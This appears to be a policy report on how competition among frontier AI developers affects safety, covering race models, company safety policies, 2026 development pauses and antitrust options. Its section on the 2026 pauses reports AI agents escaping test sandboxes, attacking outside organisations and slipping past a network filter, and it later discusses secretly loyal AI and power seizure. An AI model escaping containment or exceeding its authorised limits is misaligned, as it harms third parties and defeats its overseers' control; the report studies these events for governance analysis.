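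The result is also less reassuring about frontier AI developers than about their customers. Developers correspond to the provider in Tsoy's model, which may invest too little in safety. Its extra safety training benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with them over fees and cannot collect the full value. Tsoy mainly compares investment with the level that would maximise the industry's profit, so the result does not establish that ten agencies would be more careful than two.

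### An experiment with people

All of these predictions assume that developers respond to incentives as modelled. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 172 pairs of people behaved in a simple race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

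Choosing Unsafe more often also raised a player's risk of a setback at the end if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that a higher maximum risk would make people choose Safe more often and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. In the two most detailed analyses, when a rival chose Unsafe, the player's baseline odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round rose by 80 to 90 percent.

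The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This pattern was barely significant in one of the two detailed analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

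The experiment also gave every player one rival, so the results cannot show whether people would have been safer alone or with four. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, unlike the shared catastrophe in the race models. The tendency to copy a rival is still relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, in which each firm's expectations about the other determine whether both race.

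### The prize, the harm and the customer

Gan removes two of the model's deciding assumptions, one at a time, which shows how much each matters. The table uses three laboratories and the main scenario.

| Assumption | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for capability research | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving early helps win the prize, and others bear most of the harm | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
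| Arriving early does not help | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both changes together | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The advantage of arriving early matters more here than the hazard laboratories ignore, but the order reverses when the technology is dangerous enough. In the scenario with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, laboratories use 5.2 percent of their compute for capability research if the advantage of arriving early is removed, and 3.1 percent if they have to count all the hazard. In that scenario, making developers pay for the harm they risk would slow them more than making leadership less valuable.

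The present market gives only mixed evidence that the winner of an AI race would gain a large prize. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has passed between companies several times, and customers can switch within days, so a lead of a few weeks seems to bring little lasting advantage. The race models would fit better if a future system let its owner stay ahead, for example by doing AI research much faster than anyone else could. Developers who believe such a system is close have a reason to race now, even if they are wrong, as the Americans were about Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb.

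Gan also leaves out whether safety wins customers, but a simple extension shows what effect that could have. Suppose buyers preferred laboratories that tested their models for longer, so that each month of delay improved a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. Then k would be negative. With three laboratories, the hurdle would fall to the common rule's 0.25 percent if k were −0.005, meaning that arriving a month early would cut a laboratory's odds by half a percent. If buyers valued longer testing more than that, competing laboratories would wait longer than the common rule requires.

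Buyers can reward safety in this way only if they can recognise it before they choose. A travel agency can count a chatbot's errors because they are common, but nobody can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe from a model's everyday performance. Similarly, airlines could not take MCAS's weakness into account when they compared the 737 MAX with Airbus's aircraft, because Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

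## How have AI companies treated safety under competition?

Most race models predict that a developer with close rivals will take less care than it would alone. Several AI companies have published policies on what they would do if they had close rivals, and in 2026 some of them had to decide whether to stop work. Their policies now depend more on what rivals do, as race models would suggest. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training while competitors kept releasing AI models, which the simplest race models do not predict.

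### Clauses about competitors

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI feared that a race in the final stage of AGI development would leave no time for precautions.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It refused to use rivals as an excuse, writing that the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

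In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security was inadequate for a new model. But a footnote now covered the possibility that a rival would reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

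Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. The new promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
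| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| A close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards | No promise to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The present market is closest to the bottom row, because Anthropic has several close competitors and would struggle to get strong evidence about all of their safeguards. If its competitors disappeared, the policy would require Anthropic to be more cautious, although a company without competitors could also rewrite its policy.

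Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt the argument, because a laboratory that slowed down alone still made catastrophe less likely. But the laboratories in Gan's model are all equally careful, while Anthropic worries that less careful ones would take the lead.

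People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise its promises, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others did not. That impression was reasonable, because Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

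Later versions of the policy moved slightly back toward pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table does not cover. Anthropic's board and an outside trust must now approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway.

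Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared.

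Staying stricter than the least careful rival is a weak guarantee if that rival keeps weakening its safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of 100, OpenAI might start at 90 and a rival at 80. If the rival then fell to 50, OpenAI could drop to 51 and still be stricter. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The company does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, so the clause is better evidence that OpenAI wants the freedom to lower its safeguards than that it has lowered them.

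### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly afterward. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible, since by then it was releasing many smaller updates instead of one large one.

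Companies also began to release models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report six weeks later, after researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission. Competition may have caused these delays.

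Companies can also dispute what their own rules require. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with "high" cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework's wording supports both readings, because it requires a misalignment report for any model with high capabilities but lists this requirement in a table row about long-range autonomy.

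These cases are consistent with rivalry weakening safety, but they are a poor sample. Reporters notice late documents and hurried tests, and nobody has published how long each company tested each model.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

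On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) called the company's first pause in development over safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones when it published its account of Astra on 1 September.

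Astra had no part in the attack, so slowing its development was a precaution, taken under a rule OpenAI had written in 2025. The wider pause is harder to classify as a precaution or a reaction, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and Astra's capabilities. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but a spokesperson later told Fortune that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

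OpenAI was also late in updating its safety framework. In the 2025 version, it had expected to do so before any model reached the critical level. Eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The new safeguards include monitoring every training run and evaluation in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of this work. If all of its research had this overhead, a fixed amount of compute would support 83 percent as much research (1/1.2). Under the earlier assumption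 that research speed rises with the square root of compute, research would be about 9 percent slower.

Competitors kept releasing models during the August pause, including Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI's Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had already reported that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

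Meta disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked an outside system during a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

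OpenAI paused some work again that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

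| Company and action | Trigger | Length | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra | Possible critical cyber capability | Release some weeks late | Mainly before |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack and Astra's capability | Two weeks, longer for some runs | After |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Followed breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | After |
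| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools | Agents evading or probing outside limits | Open-ended | After |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | Open-ended | Before any release |

As of 7 October 2026, OpenAI had apparently not announced that it had resumed the work it paused in September, nor had it apparently announced a new date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its competitors had continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access.

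The August pause set OpenAI back little, because two weeks of progress is too small a gain to stand out on Epoch AI's index. Astra still set a new record on that index when OpenAI released it in September. In this, OpenAI resembles the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can wait because its rivals are behind. The open-ended September pause is a harder test, since every week gives competitors more time to catch up.

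Companies have given up more for safety when they had less competition. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started one. Anthropic chose to wait without an accident prompting it, and by doing so it probably gave up an early lead in a very large market.

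### Does having several developers increase safety work?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons to expect competing AI companies to do too little safety research. One is that the research is expensive and rivals can often use the results. Suppose a new safety method costs $30 million to develop and would save each of five companies $10 million. None of them would develop it alone, but a monopolist that owned all five products would, because it would save $50 million. Trout also suggests that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has too little reason to prevent one. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the insurance mandate he recommends.

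The companies can recover some of this loss by sharing safety practices. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its first framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three used the same basic design, which linked capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor uses if it could do so at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do this. But companies can also copy escape clauses. By early 2025, Google DeepMind had also said that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

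Competing developers can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but judged OpenAI's o3 to be as well aligned as its own models, or better.

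A monopolist's safety team could run the same tests, but it would have no other company's model for comparison and less reason to publish embarrassing results. Wood described the same benefit of comparison in the armed services. However, the companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results could not delay a launch. Around the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would still allow safety testing.

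Staff can put pressure on a company by leaving for a rival or starting one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. A researcher at a monopoly would have had to stay or leave the field. Departures can also make the original company less careful, because it loses the people most worried about safety.

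Customers provide a more mixed incentive. Businesses want reliable models, and Tsoy's model explains why competing suppliers would invest in reliability. Trout likewise expects market forces to do more to prevent product faults than catastrophes that harm outsiders. Anthropic, which promotes itself as the more cautious company, has grown faster than OpenAI, but many of its customers came for its programming tools. The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic shows that a customer can penalise a company for its restrictions.

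### Spending, staffing and ratings

No major AI company publishes safety spending figures that outsiders can compare with its spending on capability. The categories also overlap, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the promise.

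Other figures cover only part of safety work. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of employees, but that work mainly protects models from theft. OpenAI's 20 percent figure for monitoring is an estimate of what particular activities cost. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The count leaves out unpublished work and does not show how many papers there would have been with only one developer.

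Independent ratings give a rough comparison between companies. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest score, 35 percent.

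The companies with the best models generally had the best safety ratings, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take fewer safety precautions. But the leaders have also studied safety for longer, and both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish. The ratings also predate the incidents of 2026, some of the most serious of which the two top-rated companies disclosed.

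### Why the effect of concentration remains unknown

No frontier developer has been a monopolist since safety policies became common, so nobody can compare how developers treat safety with and without competition. OpenAI before 2023 comes closest to a monopolist, but its models were far less capable, so it had less to lose by testing them for longer or promising to stop development.

The events of 2026 do not distinguish between the possible causes either. Within a few weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, its next model approached a new danger threshold and American lawmakers promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also faced new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* set out in May how it would meet them. A monopolist facing the same incidents and laws might have paused for longer or kept the incidents secret.

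If researchers knew when each model became ready for testing and when testing ended, they could check whether companies cut tests short after a competitor's release. Comparing each company's testing periods over time would control for some differences between companies, and the many releases since 2024 would provide far more observations than a handful of pauses. Companies have these dates but do not routinely publish them.

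## Would merging, coordinating or splitting AI developers help?

Governments have to decide how to organise AI development without knowing how concentration affects safety. They could move the work into one national or allied project, bind private developers with a common rule, set up a public developer that focuses on safety, or use antitrust law to increase competition. The table gives the most likely effects of each option, based mainly on theory and evidence from older technologies.

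| Arrangement | Capability speed | Safety work | Security | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national or allied project | Unclear: more compute, but more bureaucracy and fewer ideas | Less domestic haste, but no rival to check the work | Better defences, but a bigger target | Greatest |
| Private developers under a common rule | Slower if the rule limits speed | More time for it | Little change unless the rule covers it | Could protect today's leaders |
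| Public developer beside private ones | Little change, or faster | More, if it shares its findings | One more target | Slightly less |
| Antitrust action | Probably faster in the long run | Less, according to most race models | More targets | Least |

### One project for the West

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task) would let its owners dominate everyone else militarily. On this view, the United States has to build it before China does.

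The comparison with the atomic bomb is slightly misleading. When Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, no American company was building a bomb of its own. A similar project for AI would have to take over staff, computers and customers from companies that already compete, and some of their best researchers might refuse to join.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They worry most that it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any developer has now, and no Western competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since the president wouldn't have to divide limited attention among several projects.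 And it would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public.

In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Someone might secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person, and few outsiders could detect it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first AGI project would advance so quickly that it became a world government in practice.

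Careful design could reduce these risks. The project could train the models and let many companies adapt and sell them, and Congress could restrict its lobbying and media investments. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that a government can reverse such policies, whereas competing companies have to serve customers to survive. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits. Naval Reactors shows that a monopoly can stay careful for decades, but its directors never controlled anything that could overpower Congress, which oversaw them.

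### Would a single project end the race?

Merging a country's AI developers into a single project would remove most of the racing between them. In Gan's main scenario, one laboratory is far less likely to cause a catastrophe than three that are racing each other, but that scenario has no foreign rival. Regulation might also restrain separate companies well enough that merging them would add little.

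The race between countries depends largely on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 48. If pooling compute cut the American time to 24 months, the United States could spend up to two years on safety and still finish first. But if China centralised in response and finished in 36 months, the American lead would be back to one year, and both countries would reach AGI a year earlier. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

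Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not know about the project, did not understand its importance, or thought they could win the race.

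Katzke and Futerman also warn that a country could lose control of such a system, or that the system could give its controllers too much power at home. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. The next table gives an example, in which higher numbers mark outcomes the United States prefers.

| | China holds back | China races |
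|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, the United States does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that China will too. Inspections could therefore prevent a race by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would not prevent a race without penalties.

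Companies now train frontier models in the same kinds of data centres that serve their customers, so inspectors probably couldn't distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI as easily as Katzke and Futerman think. Their warning about attack also applies to private developers, since China would have reason to fear any American company close to superintelligence. Merging the companies would mainly make the government's intentions more obvious.

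Supporters of a single project can reply that it would be easier to protect. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing their best model to thieves in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. A single project could face twice the risk of each developer, 20 percent, and still be safer than the five together. But Davidson and Hadshar note that a single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could instead require strong security from every developer. They think centralisation is less likely to keep models from China than from weaker thieves.

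A single project might also make it easier to bargain with China, because a government could promise to pause a project it owned and let inspectors visit a few sites. A regulator with power over several companies could offer much the same. The two countries have already begun talking without merging their developers. According to Axios, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast anyone develops AI.

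The case for a single project depends on China not speeding up much in response and on the American government keeping the project under control. The case would be much weaker if China merged laboratories soon after the United States did, or if the project were exempted early on from outside inspection.

### What competitors may agree on

Companies could instead stay separate and agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI research could count as restricting output or innovation.

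Companies cannot easily defend an agreement to limit competition by saying it improves safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

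Joint safety work can also conceal a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Many kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. The next table lists examples from Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, and adds a rough judgement of each one's risk.

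| Agreement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warning competitors about incidents | Low |
| Testing one another's models | Low if companies keep their business plans private |
| Sharing computers for safety research | Low to moderate |
| Setting a common safety standard | Moderate, because it could exclude competitors |
| Pausing development at a danger threshold | High unless a law requires it |

In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing warnings about AI, but says it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government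 in advance are liable for only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict a company's separate research, as a pacing agreement would.

Companies also lack general guidance. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful safety work.

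A speed limit set by law would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another. American courts also generally let competitors lobby together for legislation.

### The campaign to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

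Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. This was a smaller request than Amodei's, since governments could build those tools without deciding to use them.

The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not need a waiver. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that those talks appeared to be about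 cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support protecting legitimate work on security risks. An exemption for sharing information would not authorise a joint slowdown. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption to allow one, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI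 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no legal force, and leaders from Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

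Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory could still choose how much compute to spend on capability research and would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could reduce the danger in other ways, but laboratories would undo part of that reduction by going faster. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept their old speed, but only to 66 percent once they sped up.

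This finding follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits do not restrict research. An auditor who could stop a training run would in practice impose a speed limit, but the accord does not give auditors that power. Public pressure after a bad audit might still slow a company down, although the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

A voluntary pledge to slow capability research would help only slightly if just one laboratory kept it. In Gan's model of three laboratories, if one cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 65 percent, and if all three did, it would fall to 40 percent. Each would still be tempted to break the pledge secretly, because getting ahead would improve its chance of winning the prize.

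By November Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a federal judge could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill would set a common safety requirement without generally limiting how fast developers could work. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers promising more oversight of AI without yet agreeing on its form.

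A shared limit on how fast AI developers advance works only if officials can measure how much compute each developer uses for research and the limit covers everyone near the frontier. It would be failing if a company hid a large training run, or if developers outside the limit caught up while the others waited. An American law would not cover China's developers, who are already within months of the leaders.

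### Would coordination protect the leaders?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

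Regulation can unintentionally favour large companies. An audit costing $50 million a year would take 0.25 percent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10 percent for one earning $500 million. Anthropic's proposed framework partly addresses this by leaving out smaller developers. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a company that trains very large models only if the company's annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A limit on research speed could do more harm than an audit because it could stop a smaller company from catching up.

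Safety cooperation can also give members a commercial advantage. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use an unreleased model to find security flaws. Restricting access to such a model may keep it from criminals, but also denies members' competitors a valuable tool.

Several current and former antitrust officials think safety cooperation needs no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, its current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, according to Mondaq. Their position is convincing for shared tests and warnings, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree to slow down. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a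 joint slowdown needed special protection.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting companies use an antitrust exemption only if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The releases would give smaller companies something in return for the exemption. Developers could keep their newest methods private, so the policy would fall far short of the complete and immediate openness that slows laboratories in Gan's model. The releases would also make misuse harder to prevent, since nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

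### A public developer beside private ones

A public developer could pay for safety research that no company would fund alone, and share the results with everyone. In Gan's model, doubling what laboratories learn from each month of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 44 percent. The probability would fall to 32 percent if the laboratories did not respond by speeding up.

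The public developer would achieve much less by being cautious itself. If it joined Gan's three laboratories as a fourth and moved at the pace of the common rule, it would finish 51 months after them, and the odds against it beating any one of them to the prize would be about 46 to 1. The private laboratories would therefore have little reason to slow down.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project is a useful precedent, because it spread knowledge more widely than its private competitor, Celera, but also raced against it. The project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998 Celera said it would sequence the genome within three years. The public project responded by bringing its schedule forward, and both announced drafts in June 2000. The public researchers released their data quickly and freely, while Celera restricted access to its own. The economist Heidi Williams found in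 2013 that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent.

A public AI developer would face the same temptation if politicians judged it by how its models ranked against the best. If it stayed far behind, its researchers might miss dangers that appear only in more capable systems. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus, which was useful for research but well behind the best private models.

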